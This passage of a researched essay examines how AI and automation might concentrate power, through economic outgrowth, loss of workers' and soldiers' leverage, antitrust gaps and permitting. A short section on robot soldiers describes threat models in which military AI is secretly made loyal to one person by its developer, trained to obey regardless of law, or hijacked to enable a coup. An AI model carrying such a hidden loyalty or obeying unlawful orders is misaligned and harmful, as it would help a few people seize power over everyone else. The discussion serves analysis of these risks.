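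### Who would be next?

Breaking away also sets a precedent. In Davidson's example, 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the other 25. If people foresee this, they may prefer a rule against breaking away.

Davidson gives several reasons why the objection might fail. People stage coups despite the risk that someone will later overthrow them. Members of a bloc might use AI to make binding promises not to split again, or a shared ideology such as democracy might hold them together. If the leader is one country, its government can stop any group inside it from breaking away. He finds ideology and government the most compelling reasons. But the government argument doesn't apply to a bloc, which has no government above its members, and a bloc is the only candidate that already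 has more than half of world output.

### What the leader would have to do

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop its inventions from spreading. The American government would have to block many profitable sales, make its own citizens poorer for a time and shut out friendly democracies. He thinks this might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to control the economy. He considers it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, or that a bloc led by China would do something similar.

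This conclusion is a problem for the claim that AI naturally centralises power. In this argument, companies following ordinary motives would sell away the country's lead, so somebody would have to centralise control over trade before the country could outgrow the others.

A lead based on better technology would also end once everyone reached the limits of what technology can do. Davidson suggests that a leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would be extremely hard to catch. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, since the others would have strong reasons to resist.

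### A simulated race between two blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated such a contest for the research organisation RAND. A leader and a follower differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. These gaps reinforce each other. Better AI gets used more, use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys more hardware. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of three months to two years and ran thousands of simulations, randomly varying the strength of these effects in each.

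In about 20% of the simulations the two blocs converged. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. These shares depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose. One of the random numbers is the rate at which a gap in AI quality grows or shrinks when nothing else affects it. At the bottom of its range the gap (on a logarithmic scale) halves about every 2.3 years, and at the top it doubles about every 1.4 years. Positive rates make up more of the range than negative ones, so the gap widened by itself in more than 60% of the simulations, and these accounted for 96% of the hundredfold leads. Sytsma allows for such gaps because AI might improve AI, but says there is no historical precedent for the highest rates.

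Hundredfold leads are therefore common if better AI helps its owner improve AI faster than rivals can copy it. Otherwise they are rare, and nearly all of them come from the leader spending its extra income on hardware that the follower can't match. Sytsma also had followers take strong measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware once the leader was five times as rich. These prevented a hundredfold lead in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the cases with it.

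### Could a company do it?

A company would be better than a country at keeping its inventions to itself, because it can decline any sale that helps a rival catch up. Davidson still thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he finds it "strikingly plausible" that a company could.

The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, the buildings and machines used in production, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machinery that makes more machinery before its rivals' AI caught up. In Davidson's example, the company starts with $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months. If the machinery doubles every month, the company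 ends up with $512 trillion. If it doubles once a year, as Davidson and Hadshar estimated for the first robots, the company ends up with $1.7 trillion and needs more than eight years to reach $400 trillion.

Davidson later said he had become more optimistic about the company's chances, since by then it would have AI well beyond AGI and might design much faster machinery. The company would also need the government to let a private firm acquire the industrial base for an army.

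### Would countries have to copy a single planner?

In Davidson's scenario, the leader wins by growing faster than the others, however its economy is organised. Wei Dai instead expects competition between countries to favour central control itself, because governments that handed their production to one AGI, perhaps aligned to a supreme leader or a small group, would outcompete those that refused. As a precedent, Dai noted that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy looked for a while as if it might outperform the West.

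Rohin Shah asked what countries compete on, and what would make the less efficient ones disappear. Voters in a poor country might replace their government, but governments would then be competing to please voters, which Shah thought was probably not too risky. Dai answered that inefficient countries would survive but lose bargaining power, and would have little say in how humanity eventually uses the rest of the universe.

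Shah replied that this would work only if governments thought through the long-term effects of AI, considered this argument and trusted it enough to act. Slow-growing countries, unlike high-cost firms, don't go out of business. Dai conceded that the model had been too simple, and said that before any contest over the universe, the pressure would come from domestic politics, where leaders and voters want power and prestige, and from war. Shah agreed that direct military competition would push countries towards central control.

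The two ended up closer than they began, and what remains of Dai's prediction rests mostly on military rivalry. The Soviet example supports his prediction only in part, because Western countries expanded their governments but did not adopt Soviet planning. The belief that Soviet planning was more efficient also turned out to be wrong. Dai acknowledged that the episode is a warning against using theory to predict the future.

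Hadshar doubts for a different reason that economies of scale would let one country dominate. If many countries have similarly good AI, they can all work out that a single controller is best and adopt one, so a country could pull ahead only if its AI were much better than everyone else's. But each country could still end up with a single controller at home, so the same conditions that prevent a world empire might produce many centralised states.

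### How big is the gap in late 2026?

American companies have built every model at the frontier of AI since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have followed four to 14 months later, with an average lag of seven months. In mid-2026 the gap seemed to be closing. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. But by late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at up to nine months.

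Part of the change comes from the tests. On a widely used index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, by the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the index's previous version and twelfth after the index added harder tasks in software engineering and science. On an older index that the engineer Sebastian Raschka keeps fixed, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model released 64 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. 祁 thinks the harder tests are fairer because they measure whether a model can finish complex work. Running a mine or a factory is closer to that than to answering questions, so the larger estimates are probably more relevant here.

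80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, yet its lead is only about six and a half months. The lead is this small largely because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American labs have already proven and read what their researchers publish. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without such help China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. So blocking all these ways of learning from American labs, which Davidson thinks would take a huge effort, would roughly double the American lead.

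Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. For an industrial lead, the answer depends on the robot doubling time. Suppose a country can start its robotic expansion as soon as its AI is good enough, and the follower's industry stands still until its own AI reaches the same level. The table shows how much the leader's industry would grow in the meantime.

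| Doubling time of industry | Lead of 6.5 months | Lead of 13.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Three months | 4.5 times | 23 times |
| One month | 91 times | about 12,000 times |

Binder's figures suggest a doubling time of about a year with existing technology. At that rate, today's lead in AI would amount to about half a doubling. That lead becomes decisive only if machinery can copy itself within weeks or a few months.

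The United States leads in AI, but China leads in industry. China accounts for between a quarter and a third of the world's manufacturing by value, and the United States for about a sixth. China's factories also install most of the world's new industrial robots. If American industry starts at a little over half the size of China's and grows by half during a 6.5-month lead, it would still be smaller. A 13.5-month lead would put it ahead.

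China also has the advantage in electricity. Qian points out that China generates about twice as much as the United States but can't turn the surplus into AI without advanced chips, and so doubts that the surplus matters much in the race to build better models. It would matter more for building robots. Binder expects the United States to need four years to double its supply, which would bring it roughly to China's current level.

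None of this gives either country the half of world output that Davidson's argument requires. Neither has a monopoly on AI either, because other countries can download Chinese models. But a country that can download a model may not be able to run it at scale. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one recommended setup for the Chinese model Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. Hadshar's condition that rivals have similar AI therefore holds better for large states and companies than for small ones.

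### Export controls on both sides

Davidson expected that any attempt to outgrow the world would probably start with controls on chips, and these are getting tighter. The American government has restricted how data centres elsewhere in Asia may rent computing power to Chinese customers, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed new models as a result, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese chips are a poor substitute so far, and Huawei's next accelerator would run AI models at about a twenty-fifth of the speed of Nvidia's newest. Anthropic and others have also made it harder for rivals to learn from their models' output. If these measures work, the lead could grow from six or seven months towards ChinaTalk's 13 or 14. But the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to stop depending on American technology, and DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's chips.

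China controls materials instead. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and within two months some foreign carmakers and suppliers had to stop production lines. Robot motors use the same magnets. A country that leads in AI but buys its magnets from its main rival could lose more from a sudden break in trade than the rival does, and under Davidson's formula it might then no longer be the larger economy.

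## What changes when rulers no longer need workers and soldiers?

Power could also concentrate inside a country that never pulls ahead of its rivals. Rulers and owners need other people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they have to keep enough of them willing. If machines did the work and the fighting, that need would disappear, even if thousands of firms competed and a central plan worked no better than a market. This argument uses only two of the original five steps, that machines replace people and that whoever controls the machines stops needing anyone's cooperation.

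### What can people withhold?

When miners strike, their employers lose sales and the government loses tax revenue, so both have a reason to compromise. If robots dug the ore, a strike would cost neither of them anything.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because they profit from it, and because people can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. Schools, roads and fair courts raise people's earnings, which increases the income tax a state collects, and software companies have offered free meals and laundry to keep profitable staff. If AI did the work, investing in people would no longer be profitable, and Drago and Laine expect much of the investment to stop. Many parents would still want a human teacher, but parents without wages couldn't pay for one, and the state would gain nothing by paying.

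In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that nobody can seize. A government can lock up a surgeon, but it can't take the surgeon's skill and use it. Hadshar also expects AI to make it easier to turn money into power. A billionaire who wants a million workers today has to find willing people with the right skills and organise them. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies of the AI, at least until chips ran short.

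Carvalho points out that advanced economies built their welfare states partly to head off socialist revolutions after industrialisation. Elites who no longer needed or feared workers would have a reason to undo those reforms and no reason to support a basic income. He adds that people competing with AI may stop learning new skills, which would make it worthwhile to replace them even in jobs where they would otherwise have kept an advantage. He presents all this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

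Competition between AI systems wouldn't necessarily help people keep their power. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect firms to hand decisions to AI because rivals that do so will have lower costs. They think a lasting balance between several competing AIs would also be bad for people's power and access to resources.

People might find something else to withhold, such as information. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively with AI companies over its use. This gives people leverage as long as AI developers need what people write and discover. It would work less well against the owner of an automated mine, whose robots collect their own data.

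People in democracies can also vote, with or without a job. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, doubts that the vote would survive full automation. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common only for the last two centuries. Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why industrialisation may have helped democracy spread. Landowners had a lot to fear from voters, who could divide an estate into small farms. Factory owners had less to fear, because dividing up a factory would ruin it and they could threaten to build the next one abroad. They also gained from public schools, and resisting democracy was riskier for them because unrest would cause them heavy losses.

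Automation would weaken each of these reasons. Owners would gain nothing from educated voters, and machines could put down protests. Most people would depend on welfare payments and might demand much larger ones. Garfinkel would bet on a decline of democracy, though he cautions that theories about its rise are very hard to confirm. Democracy's short history is weak evidence either way, since some social practices and institutions, such as Europe's witch hunts, died out after about two centuries, while others, such as Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer.

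### How income shifts when labour's share falls

If people can't earn a living from work, their income depends on what they own or what others give them. About 60% of national income in rich countries now goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the richest tenth of people earn 30% of all wages and own 70% of all capital. The poorest half earn 20% of wages and own 2.5% of capital. The richest tenth's share of income is then

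(labour's share × 30%) + (capital's share × 70%)

With labour's share at 60%, this comes to 18% + 28% = 46%. The table shows how this total changes as labour's share falls, if everyone's share of wages and of capital stays the same.

| Labour's share of income | Richest tenth | Next 40% | Poorest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| 30% | 58% | 34% | 8% |
| 10% | 66% | 30% | 4% |

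The poorest half of the population could lose influence relative to the rich without becoming poorer. If output slightly more than tripled while labour's share fell to 10%, they would have as much income as before, but the rich could spend much more on lobbying, media and security. No firm would have to buy a rival or raise its prices for this to happen.

The example probably understates the change, because people own company shares even more unequally than other wealth. If the richest tenth owned 90% of the capital, they would receive 84% of income once labour's share fell to 10%. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The poorest half of Americans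 hold about half their wealth in housing, and modest houses can't be used to build robots.

Governments would also have to get their money elsewhere. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They suggest watching whether corporate taxes' share of revenue in other countries rises toward these levels.

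Owners could eventually stop needing people as customers too. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish two stages. In the first, labour matters less but people still consume most of what the economy makes. In the second, autonomous AI systems do most of the production and also use a growing share of the resources. A mine could sell ore to a robot factory that sells robots to the mine and to an army, without any sales to consumers. Owners would then have no commercial reason to keep the public's spending up.

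### Would the heirs of today's investors own everything?

Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would keep growing after full automation. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich pull away from everybody else because they save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated tools, each extra tool earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

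Suppose investments in machines return 30% a year. One family reinvests all its returns, and another with the same fortune spends half. After 20 years the first family is nearly 12 times as rich. Today new entrepreneurs can become richer than old families, but if AI started and ran the new companies, their profits would go to whoever owned the AI. A family that squandered its inheritance could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect nearly all wealth to end up with the heirs of those who were richest when automation happened, especially those who saved most.

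The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share can rise a long way without reaching 100%. It would reach 100% only if human labour became worthless or if capital grew faster than wages forever. For capital to keep outgrowing wages, the return on one more machine would always have to exceed what savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, plus what the machine loses in value. Albrecht puts that loss at perhaps 30% a year for the most advanced AI hardware, because fast progress quickly makes machines obsolete. The return on that hardware would therefore have to stay above 33% a year, however many machines people had already built.

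Binder's automated economy, which doubles in 14 months even after replacing worn-out equipment, would easily exceed that threshold at first, but might not always do so as ore gets worse and extra robots become less useful. The argument about power doesn't depend on labour's share falling to zero, though. Albrecht accepts that capital's share might reach 70%, at which point the richest tenth would receive 58% of all income, according to the table above.

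The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Trammell and Patel want a worldwide tax on capital that takes a larger share from larger fortunes. Albrecht answers that if savers insist on a certain return, a tax will make them build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines earn less. This objection is strong while people still work alongside machines and weakens as wages become a small part of income. Trammell and Patel later added that a flat tax on spending, paid out equally to everybody, wouldn't discourage saving. But it wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating. Everyone would have an income but would rely on the government to keep paying it.

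Other economists doubt that labour's share will fall so far. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel that people may go on paying for services because a human provides them. In one of his experiments, which used real money, people offered much more for an art print if a person rather than an AI had made it. The premium depended partly on scarcity. When Imas's team said there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, while the AI print's price didn't change. Imas says economists lack the data to forecast how large the market for human-provided work will be. Trammell expects it to stay small because machines keep producing new things to buy. A medieval Mongolian might have expected people with plenty of horses and yogurt to spend the rest of their money on singers, but people now spend very little on singers.

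If Imas is right, governments would still get much of their revenue from people, so people would keep some leverage. But they could keep their wages and still lose the power to halt production, since a strike by baristas or doctors' receptionists wouldn't stop a robotic arms factory.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful than Garfinkel about democracy. They think redistribution would become easier as long as democracy lasts, because a government would no longer have to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn. Garfinkel predicts, for the same reason, that owners would have more to fear from voters. Both could be right, in which case a lot would depend on whether voters still controlled the government when automation arrived.

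### Did oil make governments less accountable?

Governments that live off oil also earn money without needing their citizens to work, so their record is the closest available test of the intelligence curse. Drago and Laine named it after the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and treat their people worse.

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil were more likely to be authoritarian, even after he allowed for other factors. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. But comparing countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy when it discovered oil, so oil can't explain why it became one.

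Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using records that go back to 1800. If oil undermines democracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratise more slowly, as it depends more on resources. They found no such pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data by period. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. They attribute this to governments in developing countries taking control of oil profits in the 1970s, when much of the money had been going to foreign companies. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

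This suggests that who receives the profits matters more than how large they are. A government that taxed or owned its country's robots would be like an oil exporter after 1980. A government whose country rented all its AI from American companies might be closer to an oil producer in 1950, because much of the profit would go abroad. That government would have less money to buy support or pay for repression, but also less to spend on its people.

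The evidence is also more informative about dictatorships than about established democracies. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* notes that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource wealth helped them industrialise, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen.

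Dictatorships differ a lot too. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine quote research that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of about $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The research found that rulers in most Gulf monarchies built welfare states after credible threats of revolt.

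Drago and Laine are not much reassured by this, since a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear from revolt. Oil states also still need people as soldiers, police and officials, so if the resource curse comes from not needing taxpayers, a fully automated state could have a worse version of it.

### Did mass armies win people the vote?

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reports that most European laws giving everyone the vote were passed around the time of major wars. Governments that wanted large armies had to offer something in return. A promise to tax the rich after the war was more believable if soldiers could vote out a government that broke it. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old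 enough to fight was old enough to vote.

Von Knebel finds less support for the idea that rulers gave people the vote because they feared a revolt. Countries with many privately owned guns aren't noticeably more democratic. Libyans had about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. By this reading, rulers' need for their people mattered more than their fear of revolt.

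Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that technology explains much of why armies grew so large. Railways let governments move and supply huge armies in the nineteenth century. In the late twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful.

In a separate study, Scheve and Stasavage compared how inheritance tax rates changed between 1816 and 2000 in countries that mobilised for mass war and in those that didn't. Mass mobilisation raised taxes on the rich considerably, while extending the vote had little effect. This supports the leverage argument and gives reason to doubt that the vote alone will protect people once governments stop needing them.

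The United States ended conscription in 1973, and most of western Europe did so after the Cold War. Their armies shrank, but none of these countries stopped holding elections. A government's need for soldiers may therefore help people win the vote without being necessary for them to keep it. Fifty years is a short test, though, and these governments still needed workers and taxpayers the whole time.

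### Soldiers who can't refuse

Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this would no longer be true if AI that obeyed the dictator ran the main functions of the state. The difference would be greatest in the army, where people most often resist orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

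Soldiers' refusal doesn't always stop a ruler. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership imprisoned him and sent the troops in anyway, under other officers. A ruler with a human army needs only enough units that obey. A thousand robots running the same model would be more likely to all obey or all refuse.

Whether robot soldiers refuse an order depends on their training. Today's AI models turn down some requests, and a robot could refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened conscript does. It could also be trained to obey one person regardless of the law. So automating an army takes the decision whether to obey away from thousands of soldiers and gives it to the few people who control the robots' training and the chain of command.

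Replacing soldiers with machines could make it easier to seize power. Hadshar, writing for 80,000 Hours, notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that a coup today needs many people to help or at least stand aside. AI could remove that need if military systems answered to one leader, if their developer had secretly made them loyal to someone, or if an attacker took them over. All three depend on a government handing much of its force to machines without adequate checks. Competition between countries might push governments to do this quickly. Growiec and Prettner think the pressure to let AI make decisions is perhaps strongest in the military.

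A government that bought its robots from a company would depend on that company instead of on a few hundred thousand soldiers. Carvalho warns that AI companies could carry out the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off access to critical applications. This could restrain a ruler, but the ruler would only have to bargain with a few executives.

### Do drones spread military power?

New weapons have not always favoured rulers. Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who lost their position in the nineteenth century because conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. Cheap drones might also make force easier to obtain. The war in Ukraine has tested this more than any other conflict.

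Jamming is the first difficulty for anyone who wants to run a robot army from one place. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. Both armies have looked for ways round it. Some drones steer themselves to a target the pilot has chosen over the last few hundred metres, where the radio link often fails. Others trail an optical fibre many kilometres long, which nobody can jam, so the pilot keeps control to the end.

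Like jamming, short reaction times move decisions to the front line, because a defence against dozens of incoming drones has only seconds to choose which to shoot first. But a drone that picks its own route still pursues the goal its commander gave it, so this shift doesn't give anyone at the front more political power.

Cheap production spreads power more directly. Hundreds of Ukrainian firms and workshops make drones, many of them for a few hundred dollars each. Ukraine gives units points for confirmed hits, and units can spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace. This lets front-line units choose the designs that work, much as Dai's internal prices would let one division of a company choose what to buy from another. The state still pays, however, and the workshops are less independent than they look because many of the motors, batteries and magnets come from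 China.

Ukraine has also shown that a weaker force can stop a stronger one from using its weapons and bases. With hardly any large warships, it used sea drones and missiles to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of its main base in Crimea. In June 2025, it smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and attacked four air bases, one of them in Siberia. The drones damaged or destroyed bombers worth many millions of dollars each. But stopping an enemy from using an area is much easier than governing it. By June 2025, neither side's drones had produced a decisive breakthrough on land.

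Drones had not replaced soldiers either. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, but people steered the machines remotely and others had to maintain them. Ukraine had lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 earlier that year, even though drone production was rising rapidly. In July 2025 its parliament weakened the independence of two anti-corruption agencies. Thousands of people, including soldiers and veterans, protested, and parliament reversed the change nine days later. The leverage argument would predict this, since a government that needs its people to fight has strong reasons to listen to them. Pressure from the European Union, which helps to fund the government, probably mattered as well.

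Ukraine is a state with foreign allies, fighting another state. Its success doesn't show that citizens with drones could resist their own government, which could watch their purchases, jam their signals and arrest the makers. Trammell and Patel nevertheless suggest that people might get power from being able to destroy things instead of from being needed to make them. They hope a society could spread enough of that ability for ordinary people to have a say, without enabling anyone to devastate the world. It is hard to see how, because one angry person could attack a city with the same capability that lets a million people deter a tyrant.

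Governments are organising for larger robot forces. In 2025 the Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to work on drones and other autonomous systems. Putting all of a country's robot forces under one command could standardise purchases and training while leaving units to make their own decisions in battle. It would also give a future president one organisation to control instead of several.

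Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons that covers wars between states and civil wars, but not riots and other internal disturbances. Even a binding agreement under it might therefore not restrict a ruler's use of robots against protesters.

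## How far would laws and institutions hold it back?

Anyone who wanted to run all of a country's mines, power plants and robot factories would need merger approvals, land, building permits and operating licences, mostly from officials who answer to somebody else. Some of these requirements can stop a single controller from emerging, but others slow automation for every owner and might only delay that outcome by a few years.

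### Competition law limits market share, not size

Only competition law aims directly at concentration. In the United States a merger is illegal if it may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. In the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai pointed out that merging monopolies in different industries seems to do neither. If a monopoly mine bought a monopoly railway, each market would still have one seller. Rohin Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would be enough to stop such a merger, but wanted to ask a lawyer.

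Regulators can challenge some mergers between companies in different lines of business. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop the chip maker Nvidia from buying Arm, whose processor designs Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia gave up the purchase. But the FTC was protecting those rivals, and the case for blocking a merger is much weaker if the mine and the railway have no rivals left.

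Decisions in 2026 mostly fit Dai's reading. A federal court permanently blocked Henkel, the maker of Loctite glue, from buying the maker of Liquid Nails for $725 million, according to Legal 500's *Global M&A Trends* (2026). The FTC had argued that the two would hold more than 80% of the market for construction adhesives sold in shops. SpaceX, which makes rockets and owns the AI company xAI, bought the AI coding tool Cursor for $60 billion, about 80 times as much. Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) suggests that part of the attraction was access to Cursor's customers. SpaceX had completed the regulatory steps by August, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026).

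In June the FTC also ended its review of Elon Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies early, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Secures FTC Clearance to Acquire SpaceX Alumni Startup* (2026). Mesh designs the optical links between computers in data centres. Rockets, AI models, coding tools and data centre parts are different markets, so one owner can expand into all of them without gaining a large share of any. The argument for a single controller depends on this kind of growth across industries.

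Companies can also combine without a merger. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay the chip start-up Groq $20 billion for a licence to its technology, and Groq's chief executive moved to Nvidia. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* explains that such deals often escape the rule requiring companies to notify regulators before they merge, because the buyer acquires neither shares nor assets. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia was trying to avoid scrutiny. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* reports, citing people familiar with the inquiry, that Nvidia might have to pay a fine but probably wouldn't have to undo the deal.

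A court may find that a company has an illegal monopoly and still not break it up. In April 2025 a judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology. In September 2026 the same judge refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, and instead ordered it to work with rival systems under six years of monitoring. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the court in Google's search case also chose rules of conduct over a break-up.

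Competition law hardly restricts companies that grow without buying others, and this is its biggest gap for this argument. American law forbids companies to win or keep a monopoly by unfair means, but they may become dominant by selling something better or cheaper. A company whose robots build more robots would not need to buy other companies to grow. Competition law also does little to restrain a government. Shah therefore worried less about companies than about a state that used AGI to free itself from its voters.

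Competition law can even hinder efforts to slow AI development or resist concentration. In September 2026 subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The complaint cites a call for "coordinated pacing" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Vincent and colleagues, who want writers and researchers to bargain collectively with AI companies, ask governments to clarify that antitrust law permits such alliances.

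### Property rights can also protect a monopoly

Property rights make a takeover slower and more expensive. If a robot company needs ore and the mine's owner won't sell, the company has to pay more or look elsewhere. But an owner who refuses one offer may accept the next, especially from a buyer whose wealth doubles every year. Once one company owned most of the robots, the same rights would stop anyone else from taking them.

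Governments can override owners. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale. Officials had already summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country. Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* said it was unclear how China could enforce the order against a company in Singapore. By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). The order stopped a large American company from getting larger, but only because one government had the power to cancel a private sale in another country.

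### Town councils against data centres

Permits delay automation. In Aurora, Colorado, residents spent months opposing a 500-megawatt data centre, which would have been the largest announced in the state. On 23 November 2026 the developer dropped it, and the city council stopped reviewing new data centre applications across much of the city until September 2027 at the latest. A few days later residents learned that, hours before the pause began, Microsoft had applied to build a smaller one. OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026) lists ten other cities and counties in Colorado that paused data centres during the year.

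Denton, Texas, also adopted a 90-day data centre moratorium in December (CBS News, *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*). More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have adopted pauses since February, lasting several months to a year. In Finland, a regulator ordered a Google subsidiary to stop building two data centres until it had completed an environmental assessment, according to The Brockovich Report's *Another One Bites The Dust... (& Another One...)*.

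These pauses are temporary for legal as well as political reasons. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) says that American courts would almost certainly strike down a permanent ban, because a town can't exclude a lawful use of land altogether. Projects can also move, and two Republican legislators quoted in Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* argue that projects North Carolina refuses will go to Virginia or overseas. Opponents reply that pauses are spreading nationwide, which leaves fewer places to move to.

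Requiring permits doesn't favour many owners over a single one. Aurora's council would have paused an application from a cooperative as readily as one from Vantage, the company behind the abandoned project. Large companies can also cope better with delays, because they can apply in several places at once and have the money to wait. Slow permits for mines and power lines favour the companies that already own some. If a new mine takes 16 years to open, anyone who starts one now won't compete with existing owners until then.

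### Taking the robotaxis off the freeway

Licensing lets officials withdraw permission when a machine fails. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, began driving on California's freeways in November 2025. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways until it could show that it had fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

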